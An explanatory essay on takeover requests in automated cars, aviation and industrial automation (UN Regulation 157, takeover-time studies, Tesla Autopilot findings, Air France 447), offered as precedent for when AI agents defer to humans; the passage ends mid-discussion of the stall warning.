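# Takeover requests in automated driving and robotics as precedent for deference by AI agents

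## What a takeover request is and what can trigger one

Mercedes-Benz's automated driving system, Drive Pilot, could steer, brake and monitor the road in a traffic jam on a Californian freeway while the driver did something else. The California DMV, the state's motor-vehicle regulator, allowed the system to drive at no more than 40 miles per hour, so the driver had to take the wheel again once traffic sped up. The car signalled this, and according to Good Morning America the driver had ten seconds to respond before an emergency stop. *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (electrive, 2026) reported that BMW was giving up its comparable system, after Mercedes had given up Drive Pilot, because such systems work in few situations and cost a lot.

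The signal in the Mercedes is a takeover request, an automated system's notice that a human must resume control. Engineers have designed handovers for decades, in aircraft and factories as well as in cars, and for each design they have to decide when the machine should stop acting alone and give a decision to a human. Deference means giving up the decision in this way, whether by handing over control, asking a question or stopping. Developers of AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools now have to decide when those systems should defer.

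Takeover time runs from the request, or from the critical event if no request came, until the human acts on the controls. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, count only a deliberate action, not just putting hands on the wheel. Researchers usually detect such an action as a turn of the steering wheel by more than two degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond 10 percent of its travel. The time budget runs from the request until the system can no longer cope. For a handover to be safe, the takeover time must fit within this budget. Disengagement is a broader term for any switching off of automated driving during a trip, including when a driver grabs the wheel without a takeover request.

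### Who has to respond

The car industry takes its vocabulary from SAE International, an engineering society. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021) sorts driving systems into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere a human could drive). The levels that matter for handovers are 2, 3 and 4, because they differ in who has the duty to respond.

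At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the human is still the driver, watches the road throughout and corrects the system's mistakes. The driver must be ready to do all of the driving immediately, so designers don't have to give the driver a time budget for taking over.

At Level 3 the system does all of the driving under set conditions, and the human must take over on request. SAE distinguishes this duty from monitoring. A Level 3 driver need only be receptive to a signal, just as a person can hear a fire alarm without having monitored it. The system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. The human must also react to an obvious breakdown that produces no request, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side.

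A Level 4 system may prompt a passenger to drive, but the passenger can ignore the prompt because the system must reach a safe stop without help. The short descriptions in SAE International's 2026 edition of the *Taxonomy* also distinguish Level 3, which requires a human to drive after an alert or an evident malfunction, from Level 4, which does not require a human to drive to mitigate risk.

All of this describes what designers expect of people. SAE International still counts a person who neglects the road as the driver. Similarly, a person can be designated as the fallback without being ready to take over.

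### Handing over, asking and stopping

Level 3 driving systems rely on a human to take over when asked. In one of SAE International's illustrations, a system built for freeway traffic jams reaches a crash scene that it cannot get past. It issues a takeover request, and the human drives around the wreckage.

A system can also ask for advice while keeping control. When a distant human advises a driverless vehicle but does not steer it, this is called remote assistance. In SAE's example, a Level 4 vehicle encounters unannounced roadworks and reports that it cannot proceed. A remote worker supplies a new path, and the vehicle follows it. The industry guidance in AVSC (2023) likewise limits the remote worker to suggestions and recommendations. If the distant human operates the brakes and steering, this is called remote driving, and the human has taken control.

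When a vehicle cannot continue and no human takes over, it seeks a stable stopped state called its minimal risk condition. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes this as where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped, and SAE International's definition covers both stopping in the current lane and manoeuvring out of traffic. "Minimal" is therefore relative, since a car stopped in a fast lane meets the definition but may still be hit from behind.

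### Four triggers

Something has to set the deference off. Four kinds of trigger recur across cars, robots and software:

- A detected sensor or hardware fault: a radar fails, and the car slows down and issues a takeover request.
- A check that the operational domain still holds: the lane markings disappear for a long stretch, and the system needs them.
- A confidence score below a threshold: a program labels an object "empty bag" with a score of 0.55, and its designers require 0.90.
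- A human or outside system that intervenes: a driver feels the brakes pull the car to the left and switches the automation off.

A system's operational domain, which engineers call its operational design domain, is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that its designers built it for. Drive Pilot's domain was narrow. Besides the speed limit, the California DMV restricted it to highways in daylight and ruled out construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. The car can check some of these conditions with a clock and a speedometer. Others need dedicated equipment, such as the moisture sensor that Electrek (2022) noted in the car's wheel well.

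Even with good sensors, the edge of a domain is blurry. SAE International describes a system that needs visible lane lines. When the lines disappear briefly, the system relies on a digital map or follows the car in front, without alerting the human. When they disappear again for longer, it issues a takeover request. SAE leaves it to the driving system to determine how long a gap must last to count as an exit from the domain.

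### Self-diagnosis and external checks

That makes the domain check partly a form of self-diagnosis, in which a system uses its own sensors or model to judge whether it is failing or unsure. Confidence scores are the purest form of self-diagnosis. Much fault detection is also self-diagnosis, since at Levels 3 to 5 the driving system monitors its own performance. The weakness is that whatever impairs the driving may also impair the diagnosis. If a camera program mistakes a white lorry for sky, the same program produces the confidence score for that classification.

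An external check tests the system or its surroundings without relying on the system's own judgement. For example, a fence switch cuts a robot's power when someone opens the gate, whether or not the robot's software has noticed a person.

Independence is always a matter of degree, and it depends on how many causes of failure a check shares with the thing it checks. Suppose a car has two cameras, and a program raises an alarm whenever their pictures differ. This is better than one camera, but if both sit behind the same windscreen, one splash of mud can cover both, and the alarm won't sound because the pictures still match. Replacing one camera with a radar solves that problem, but a power failure could still disable both sensors. Mercedes dealt with some of these shared failures by duplicating systems. Electrek reported that cars with Drive Pilot carried supplemental steering, braking and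 electrical systems, so that the car would remain manoeuvrable during the handover if one had a fault.

### Misses and false alarms

Any trigger can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm when there is none. An example in SAE International's section on remote assistance amounts to a false alarm: a driverless car stops for an object that looks too big to drive over, and a remote worker sees through the car's cameras that it is an empty bag.

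Designers cannot eliminate both errors by tuning the system. For example, suppose the car in that scene scores each object from 0 to 1 for "safe to drive over", and stops to ask for help when the score falls below a threshold.

| Object in the lane | Score | Threshold at 0.60 | Threshold at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty bag | 0.95 | drives on | drives on |
| Flattened cardboard | 0.85 | drives on | stops: false alarm |
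| Bag with a brick inside | 0.80 | drives on: miss | stops |
| Crumpled paper | 0.70 | drives on | stops: false alarm |
| Piece of truck tyre | 0.40 | stops | stops |

Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.90 removes the one miss but adds two false alarms. No threshold gets all five objects right, because the brick scores higher than the crumpled paper. A better sensor might separate the two.

The right threshold for a request depends on how harmful a needless request and a missed one would be, which varies with the form of deference. The safety engineer Philip Koopman, interviewed for AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, thought that frequent calls to remote assistance were an economic worry and not a safety one. He was more concerned about a car that fails to call because it is "driving confused without realizing it". That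 seems right for a stationary car with a paid worker on call. It seems less right for a driver who has to take the wheel, because false alarms can lead drivers to ignore later requests. Liang and colleagues cite research in which drivers could take a very early request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they then decide not to respond.

Misses are also harder to study because no signal marks when a person should take over. In 2022, after an experiment on unprompted takeovers, Sebastian Pannasch, a psychologist at TU Dresden, warned that automated vehicles will not recognise and report every critical situation. By his team's count, less than a tenth of the published work dealt with missing prompts.

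### Bainbridge's ironies

Even a correctly triggered, timely takeover request depends on the person who receives it. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mostly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation tends to make this person's job harder. Designers regard the human operator as unreliable and automate what they can. This leaves the operator with the hardest tasks, the ones the designers could not work out how to automate.

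Automation takes away operators' practice at manual control. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots back and forth around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automated process may have become a novice again. Takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so it requires more skill than average.

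Besides practice, operators need a mental picture of what the process is doing and what it will do next, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build it. An operator who must act at once doesn't have that time and so acts on minimal information.

Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore monitor the system for the operator, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

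Her remedies depended on how much time was available to respond. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If a process can be left alone for several minutes, a human can work out what is happening. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. An aircraft in flight is hard to fit into this scheme because somebody or something has to stabilise it first.

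It is debatable how far this applies to cars. Most owners of a Level 3 car still drive by hand outside its narrow domain, so their skills should fade less than those of a plant operator who uses the controls twice a year. The point about the mental picture applies more strongly to drivers, because they have only seconds to build one.

### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions through software tools. If asked to fix a fault in a program, it might search the files, edit some of them, run the program and use the result to choose its next step. It can defer in each way a vehicle can. It can leave the rest of the task to the user, ask which of two readings of an instruction the user meant and then carry on, or stop and report what is left to do. The software around the model can also show a permission prompt, which is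 a request that a human approve one proposed action before it runs.

Triggers for AI agents also range from self-diagnosis to external checks. If the model writes a question because its own output indicates doubt, that is self-diagnosis. A fixed rule in the surrounding software that holds back every command to delete files is close to an external check, because it applies however confident the model's output sounds. The essay *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's paper to office work that agents do while a human operator monitors them and may step in when something goes wrong.

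## The ten-second warning in Level 3 cars and how long drivers need

Drive Pilot gave drivers ten seconds to respond, which matches a figure in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), an international rule for Level 3 cars. Countries that apply the regulation use it to approve automated lane keeping systems, which steer within a lane and control speed for long stretches without input from the driver. These systems may run only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. While a system is on, it must do all the driving and handle every situation, including its own failures, but the driver can override it at any time.

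The regulation's term for a takeover request is a "transition demand". After starting one, a car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. The time the driver has before reaching the problem depends on what triggered the request, and can be less than ten seconds.

### What triggers a request

Planned events, such as the exit where the driver's route leaves the motorway, are the easiest trigger to handle because the system knows about them in advance. The system must start the request early enough that the car could still stop before the exit if the driver never responded.

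An unplanned event is one that designers expect to happen on some trips without knowing when. The regulation's examples are roadworks, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle, missing lane markings and a load falling off a lorry. The system must request a takeover as soon as it detects such an event, which may be much less than ten seconds away. If a car travelling at 130 km/h detects a fallen load 200 metres ahead, it will reach it in about five and a half seconds. The regulation requires the system to handle that case without relying on the driver. The system must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates, and it must brake if a collision is imminent, at full force if necessary.

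The system also issues a takeover request as soon as it detects a failure. It continuously checks itself for faults and monitors how far its sensors can reliably detect objects. A fault that these checks miss produces no request.

The other triggers concern the driver. A request starts if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second, undoes the seat belt or appears to be unavailable. It also starts if the driver presses a pedal or uses the indicator firmly enough to rule out an accidental touch.

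Carmakers have to declare the types of situation in which their system will issue a takeover request, and an approval body's testers assess the design. The system may therefore issue no request in a situation the carmaker did not anticipate.

### From the first signal to the stop

A takeover request must begin with a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both. If the driver is watching a film on one of the car's displays, the display must stop showing it at the same moment. This requirement does not cover a phone in the driver's hand.

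Within four seconds, the warning must become stronger and include vibration, unless the car is already stationary, and it must stay at that level until the request ends. Meanwhile the system keeps driving. It may slow down but may not stop unless the situation requires it, with an exception for warning jolts at low speed. It must also operate equipment such as the wipers, lights and demister, so that the driver doesn't take over with a fogged windscreen.

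The driver can end the request by steering against the system, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. If the driver just takes hold of the wheel, the system must confirm that the driver is attentive before it switches off, for example by checking that they are looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors.

If the driver does none of this, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, the automatic stop that brings it to its minimal risk condition. The manoeuvre may begin no sooner than ten seconds after the start of the request, but a carmaker can choose a longer wait. The hazard lights come on, and the car aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It has to stop where the risk is lowest. That may be the hard shoulder if the system can change lanes, and otherwise it is usually the car's current lane. The driver can still take over while the car slows. Once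 the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the driver has to restart the engine before using it again.

The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h, although a system that goes faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the automatic stop. The ten-second minimum stayed the same, so a car can now travel more than twice as far during the wait.

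| Time since the request began | What happens | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds at the latest | The warning becomes stronger | 67 m | 144 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | The automatic stop may begin | 167 m | 361 m |
| 14 seconds (at 60) or 19 seconds (at 130) | The car is stationary | 201 m | 524 m |

The last row assumes the car keeps its speed for the full ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. Under those assumptions, a car doing 130 km/h has to issue its request more than half a kilometre before a planned exit. Gentler braking would require a longer distance, and slowing down during the wait would shorten it.

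### What a severe failure changes

The ten-second minimum has an exception. If the automated system or the vehicle has a severe failure, the car may begin the automatic stop immediately and brake harder than usual.

A severe failure of the automated system affects an essential component, such as an electronic control unit, and must be very unlikely to occur. Losing one sensor doesn't count as severe unless something else also compromises safety, so the system has to be able to keep driving while the driver responds. A severe vehicle failure, such as a failed power supply, failed brakes or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, would affect a human driver too.

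The regulation permits an immediate stop in these cases but doesn't require one. Carmakers must declare which failures will lead to it. Under the United Nations text, a system in this state may no longer meet the other requirements, and it need only "aim at enabling a safe transition of control back to the driver". This seems unavoidable, because no rule can make a car with failing brakes drive normally for ten more seconds. But drivers may therefore get the least warning when driving by hand is hardest, which is close to what Bainbridge described in industrial plants.

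### How the car checks that the driver is available

A ten-second warning is useless to a sleeping driver, so the car has to monitor the driver throughout the trip. It looks for signs of availability such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate head or body movements, and use of the controls. If fewer than two signs have indicated in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, the car must immediately give a distinct warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must start a takeover request.

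Suppose a driver loses consciousness just after showing the required signs, and the carmaker uses the longest time the regulation allows at each step. The warning starts after 30 seconds, the takeover request after 45 and the automatic stop after 55. At 130 km/h the car would by then have travelled almost two kilometres with nobody able to take over. A carmaker can set shorter limits. The system is also still driving during this time, so the delay is dangerous mainly if something else goes wrong during it.

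The check is also meant only to establish that the driver is available. A driver who is reading counts as available because they blink, move and have their eyes open. That fits the duty of a Level 3 driver, but the check gives little indication of how quickly the driver could work out what is happening on the road.

### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Few people can still receive such a request. Mercedes and BMW, the first two carmakers to sell Level 3 in Europe, have both given it up for now. Padeanu (2026) reported in November, in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, that BMW does not offer its system on the facelifted 7 Series, although development continues. In the same month, Auto24's *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США* (2026) covered Mercedes's decision to drop Level 3 from its new cars in the United States. Stellantis,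 which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, announced in February 2025 that its system was ready, but shelved it before any car with it went on sale. A buyer in Europe or the United States therefore probably could not get a new Level 3 car in late 2026.

The carmakers retreated from Level 3 because it was expensive, worked only in a narrow range of conditions and was little used, according to an industry analysis cited in 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026). The carmaker also takes on part of the responsibility for driving, which raises testing costs and legal risk. Both German companies now focus on Level 2 systems that work in more places. The reasons for the retreat had little to do with takeover times, so it is evidence about the business case for Level 3 and doesn't settle whether ten seconds is long enough.

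In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved its first global rules for automated driving systems in general, beyond lane keeping on motorways. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum adopted identical rules under two agreements because the United States, Canada and China do not belong to the agreement that includes Regulation 157. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gave that agreement's member countries six months to object. The new regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object, so it could enter into force at the end of January 2027.

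A summary of the negotiations in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the new rules also rely more on a carmaker's safety management, its documented case that the system is safe, and monitoring after sale than on strict tests with pass or fail criteria. A fixed number of seconds for the warning is one such criterion. China is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4, and Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported that these will strengthen user training to prevent misuse.

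### How quickly drivers respond

Researchers had measured takeover times for years before these cars went on sale. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers under each set of conditions. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, so by this measure a ten-second warning looks generous.

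However, the average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and came from very different tasks. In an experiment near the fast end, participants took 0.87 seconds to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign. The slowest average came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown.

To find out what made drivers faster or slower, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within studies, looked for correlations across studies, and combined both approaches in a statistical model. Urgency had one of the largest effects. Takeover times averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations, which mostly meant a collision no more than eight seconds away, 3.03 seconds at medium urgency, and 3.95 seconds at low urgency. A request made ten seconds before a collision would count as medium urgency, and one with no collision in prospect as low. For Level 3, an average of three to four seconds may therefore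 be a better starting point than 2.72.

In studies that tested drivers both with and without a handheld device, holding one also added 1.33 seconds on average. The driver has to put the device down or drop it before steering. A visual task that left the hands free, such as watching a fixed screen, added only 0.29 seconds. The rule about the car's own displays therefore looks less useful than it first appears, because it addresses the smaller delay.

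Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or a vibration than to a purely visual request, though only a few studies made each comparison. Regulation 157 requires a sound or vibration from the start, which rules out purely visual requests. Drivers who received any kind of request responded 0.58 seconds faster than those left to notice the problem themselves.

Age had no consistent effect, but drivers took longer in heavier traffic. In one experiment included in the review by Liang and colleagues, young drivers without a secondary task needed 2.58 seconds on an almost empty road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation changed these times only slightly.

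### Why more time makes drivers slower

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. In studies that tested both a short and a long time budget, the long one increased takeover time by 1.35 seconds on average. Six experiments in Liang and colleagues' review show this pattern and its exceptions.

| Speed | Time budgets tested | Mean takeover times | Time budget recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
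| 60 km/h | 3, 7, 11 and 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 s | 15 s |
| 64 km/h | 5, 8 and 10 s | 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 s | at least 8 s |
| 72 km/h | 4.5 and 7.5 s | 2.07 and 1.91 s | 7.5 s |
| 97 km/h | 4 and 7 s | 1.75 and 1.79 s | 7 s |
| 110 km/h | 4 and 8 s | 2.28 and 2.80 s | 8 s |
| 120 km/h | 5 and 7 s | 2.10 and 2.89 s | at least 7 s |

Takeover time probably reflects motivation as well as ability. A driver four seconds from a crash brakes first and looks around later, but with fifteen seconds the same driver can finish a sentence, put the phone away and check the mirrors before touching the controls. The drivers with a 60-second countdown probably took almost 20 seconds because they had no reason to hurry, not because they needed that long.

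This makes it hard to set a time budget from measured takeover times. Suppose engineers give drivers five seconds, measure an average takeover time of two seconds, and conclude that five is plenty. The drivers may have been that fast only because they were rushing, and some may have braked or swerved without knowing what was beside them. Engineers who instead allow a minute and measure twenty seconds may conclude that drivers need far more time than they do.

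Liang and colleagues therefore consider both the speed and the outcome of a takeover. They treat the time budget as the sum of the takeover time and a buffer in which the driver can complete the manoeuvre and settle into driving. Across the experiments with both a recommended budget and reported takeover times, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6.00 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds, a little under the ten in the regulation.

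I would not put much weight on how well those numbers agree.

In five of the six experiments in the table, the recommended budget was the longest one the researchers tried. A study that tests only four and seven seconds can show that seven is better, but not whether twelve would be better still, so the average buffer partly reflects what researchers chose to test.

A very long budget can make the request seem like a false alarm, and it makes the takeover inefficient. Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes improve as the budget grows beyond the takeover time, level off, and then slowly get worse. This inverted U is so far a qualitative proposal, and its peak probably varies. One experiment tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and found ten seconds acceptable, while in another, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues conclude that cars should predict how long the driver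 will need in each situation and time the request accordingly. This would work well for planned exits, but it can't give the driver more time when a sensor detects an obstacle late.

### Hands on the wheel, understanding and stable control

Takeover time ends when the driver takes deliberate action. Drivers reach other milestones before and after that, and whether ten seconds is long enough depends on which milestone matters.

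Getting the hands back on the wheel is partly a reflex, and studies in Liang and colleagues' review found that the time it took varied little between takeover scenarios. The German insurers' accident research unit measured the steps separately in a driving simulator for *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving* (2016). Among heavily distracted drivers, 90 percent had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within six to seven seconds, and 90 percent had switched off the automation within seven to eight seconds. These figures are much higher than the 2.72-second average partly because they describe slower drivers rather than the typical one.

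It took 12 to 15 seconds for 90 percent of the same drivers to look at the mirror and the speedometer. By then many had been driving by hand for several seconds without knowing what was behind them or how fast they were going.

A glance at a mirror shows only that the driver has started to gather information. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, tried to measure understanding more directly. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, lasting 1 to 20 seconds, and asked them to reconstruct the final scene by placing the cars on a view from above. Placement accuracy improved with clip length up to about 7 to 12 seconds, then levelled off. Judgements of the other cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. The participants only had to watch, so a driver who also has to put down a phone and steer might need longer.

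Drivers take even longer to steer stably. In *Transition to Manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) switched off the automation in a simulator and tracked how well drivers kept their position in the lane. Drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize. They were steering throughout that time, but less steadily than they did later.

Ten seconds is therefore enough for nearly all alert drivers to get their hands on the wheel. It is about enough for them to learn where the other cars are, but too short for them to judge those cars' speeds well or steer as well as they normally do. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the driver has to do next. Holding the lane on a straight, empty motorway requires little understanding of the surroundings, but changing lanes around a crash in fast traffic requires judging the speed of a car approaching from behind, and speed is what drivers take longest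 to judge. Regulation 157's attention check can confirm that a driver is looking at the road, but a driver can look for two seconds without understanding the situation.

### What simulators and averages hide

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. The realism of the simulator made no significant difference to takeover times, which is mildly reassuring, but nobody can get hurt in even the most realistic simulator.

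Takeover times are not always longer in real cars. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, less than half the figure from the combined studies. Test drivers are usually there to watch for trouble, so their times are weak evidence of how quickly an owner watching a film would take over.

Participants in an experiment also tend to expect a takeover, because they have come to a laboratory to use an automated car and something will probably happen within the hour. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues compared, people were one second faster the second time they took over. An owner might go for months without an urgent request and then get one on a dull commute, and surprise can slow even trained pilots. Zhang and colleagues could not analyze the effects of drowsiness or the length of the automated drive, because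 too few studies had recorded them. In the few studies in which drivers had their eyes closed beforehand, takeover took 1.19 seconds longer than for alert drivers.

An average takeover time doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they matter most for safety. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures variation between group averages, not between individual drivers. Individual takeover times are skewed, with many fast responses and a long tail of slow ones. Groups with slower averages also had more variation among their members.

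In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Suppose their times followed a log-normal distribution, which is a common skewed distribution. About one driver in twenty would then take more than 7.8 seconds, and about one in eighty would take more than ten. If a million such drivers each received one request, roughly 12,000 would not have acted when the automatic stop began. The exact number depends on the assumed distribution, and these drivers were in no hurry, but it would be above zero under any plausible distribution. Takeover-time statistics also leave out drivers who never respond, because they have no takeover time to record.

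For this reason, the automatic stop matters at least as much as the length of the warning. If the driver doesn't take over in time, a Level 3 car that meets the regulation stops automatically. Most cars with driving automation on the road today are Level 2, where the driver is the fallback.

### Autopilot's last second

The best-known road evidence comes from Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. In June 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published findings on sixteen crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact.

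No driver can use a handover that late. Even in urgent situations, the average takeover time in experiments is more than two seconds, and a car at motorway speed covers about 30 metres in one second. Autopilot's switching off therefore did not work as a takeover request in these sixteen crashes, and the drivers could only have avoided them by noticing the danger themselves.

The finding doesn't show that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off just before a crash so that the company could blame the driver, although some people took it that way. A driver who brakes at the last moment switches Autopilot off, and emergency braking may also play a part. Switching off so late wouldn't hide a crash from NHTSA, because its reporting rules cover any crash in which the automation was on within the previous 30 seconds. The finding also doesn't give a failure rate, because NHTSA selected cases that had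 ended in a crash, which leaves out every occasion on which Autopilot or its driver avoided one. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so Tesla never owed its drivers a ten-second warning.

NHTSA also found that, where video was available, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before the collision. Yet most of these drivers appeared to be meeting Autopilot's requirement to keep their hands on the wheel, and nine of the eleven cars had given no reminder to pay attention until the last minute before the crash.

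NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after examining hundreds more crashes. For 109 of them, it could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. This was five seconds or more in 59 crashes, and ten seconds or more in 19. The drivers in those 19 crashes had at least as much time as Regulation 157 gives a Level 3 driver, but they had to notice the hazard without a takeover request.

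## Autopilot disconnection on Air France 447 and single-sensor automation on the 737 MAX

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. Airline pilots should be better at taking over than drivers, because two trained people sit at the controls and an aircraft in cruise has nothing nearby to hit. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's civil aviation accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructs the minutes after the disconnection from flight recorders that lay on the seabed for almost two years.

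### Three airspeed probes in one cloud

An A330 measures its speed with Pitot probes, heated tubes that face into the airflow. A computer calculates the speed from the difference between the pressure in the tube and the pressure of the surrounding air. The aircraft has three probes, each with its own processing, so that the pilots and the automation still have a speed reading if one fails.

The flight-control computers combine the three readings by voting. Normally they use the median. If one reading differs too much from the other two, the computers reject it and average the rest. If the remaining two then diverge, there is no majority, so the computers reject both. The readings below are made up, except for 272 and 97 knots, which BEA gives as an example of a true speed and what an iced probe might show.

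| Probes iced | Readings in knots | Result of comparing them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 271, 272, 273 | uses the median, 272 |
| One | 97, 272, 273 | rejects 97 and uses 272.5 |
| Two, to different degrees | 97, 180, 272 | finds no agreement and rejects all three |
| Two, to the same degree | 97, 98, 272 | rejects 272, the only correct reading |

The last row shows that voting works only if the probes fail independently. When one cause disables several parts meant to back each other up, engineers call it a common-cause fault. Ice crystals in high storm clouds can produce this kind of fault. They bounce off the outside of a probe but can collect inside the tube faster than the heater melts them. Because all three probes fly through the same cloud, they can all be blocked at once, usually for a minute or two.

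Airbus had allowed for this with a separate check. If the voted speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second, the computers treat the drop as a sign that several probes are blocked, because an airliner in cruise cannot slow down that quickly.

Agreement between probes can also mislead pilots after a disconnection. BEA examined thirteen other cases in which A330s or similar A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. In seven of them the crew switched an autopilot back on during the event, and in two of those seven the two matching speeds were both wrong. In December 2010 EASA, the European aviation regulator, told crews to wait until the speeds had been consistent for 30 seconds before switching the autopilot back on.

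EASA also banned the model of probe that flight 447 had carried, and allowed its successor from the same manufacturer in only one of the three positions. Using probes from two manufacturers reduces the chance that all three ice up together. Air France later fitted the other manufacturer's probe in all three positions, giving up that diversity for a probe it presumably trusted more.

### From disconnection to impact

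On flight 447 the speed readings began to fall at about 2:10:04 UTC, and the autopilot switched off a second later. This was reasonable, because an autopilot that relies on a false speed reading can move the controls in ways that don't suit the aircraft's real speed.

The flight controls also changed mode after the speed readings failed. In the A330's normal mode, computers limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The limit lets a pilot pull the stick all the way back without stalling the aircraft. The new mode had a stall warning but no such limit, and the controls responded differently when the aircraft rolled.

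The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit.

| Time after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The pilot flying says he has the controls and starts to pull the nose up |
| 0:05 to 0:08 | The stall warning sounds twice, for about a second or less each time |
| 0:11 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 0:31 | The left-hand display shows a valid speed again |
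| 0:46 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 1:00 | All three speed displays agree again, at 185 knots |
| 1:37 | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The pilot flying took the controls almost at once, a quick response by the measure used in driving studies. He pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, losing speed as it gained height. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft left the range of speeds and altitudes in which it could fly normally.

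The pilot did not need to act so fast. BEA simulated the first 49 seconds and found that without his inputs the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but hardly changed altitude. The procedure for unreliable airspeed was also simple. The crew had to switch off the remaining automation, set a known nose angle and thrust, and wait. The original fault lasted about a minute. For the rest of the flight the aircraft was stalled, although its engines and controls worked.

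### What the crew saw and heard

An alarm called the cavalry charge sounded when the autopilot disconnected. As the aircraft climbed away from its assigned altitude, an altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. To silence it, a pilot had to press an unlit button next to a lit one. After 42 seconds someone pressed the lit button, which did not stop the sound.

Meanwhile, a central screen with room for seven lines showed messages in an order that kept changing. They reported that the autopilot and automatic thrust had switched off and that the flight controls had lost protections. One gave a maximum speed, but none gave a minimum. BEA thought this could suggest that the main danger was flying too fast, and raising the nose is a natural way to slow down. The pilot flying later said he had the impression that they had speed, and he tried to extend the air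 brakes.

The flight director, which draws green crossbars on each pilot's display to show where to point the nose, may have made things worse. The bars disappeared when the speed data became invalid and returned automatically when two sources agreed, each time suggesting that the guidance was good again. But the flight director's target had changed from the cruising altitude to a rate of climb. As the long stall warning began, the bars indicated a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, when the pilots needed to lower the nose. BEA could not establish that the pilot was following the bars, but the aircraft's nose stayed close to where they pointed.

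### Why the stall warning fell silent

The stall warning depended partly on the Pitot probes, even though separate sensors measure the angle of attack. The angle that triggers the warning varies with the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, which the computers calculate from the Pitot probes. In the first seconds, falsely low speed readings probably raised the trigger angle to about 10 degrees and cut off warnings that should have continued.

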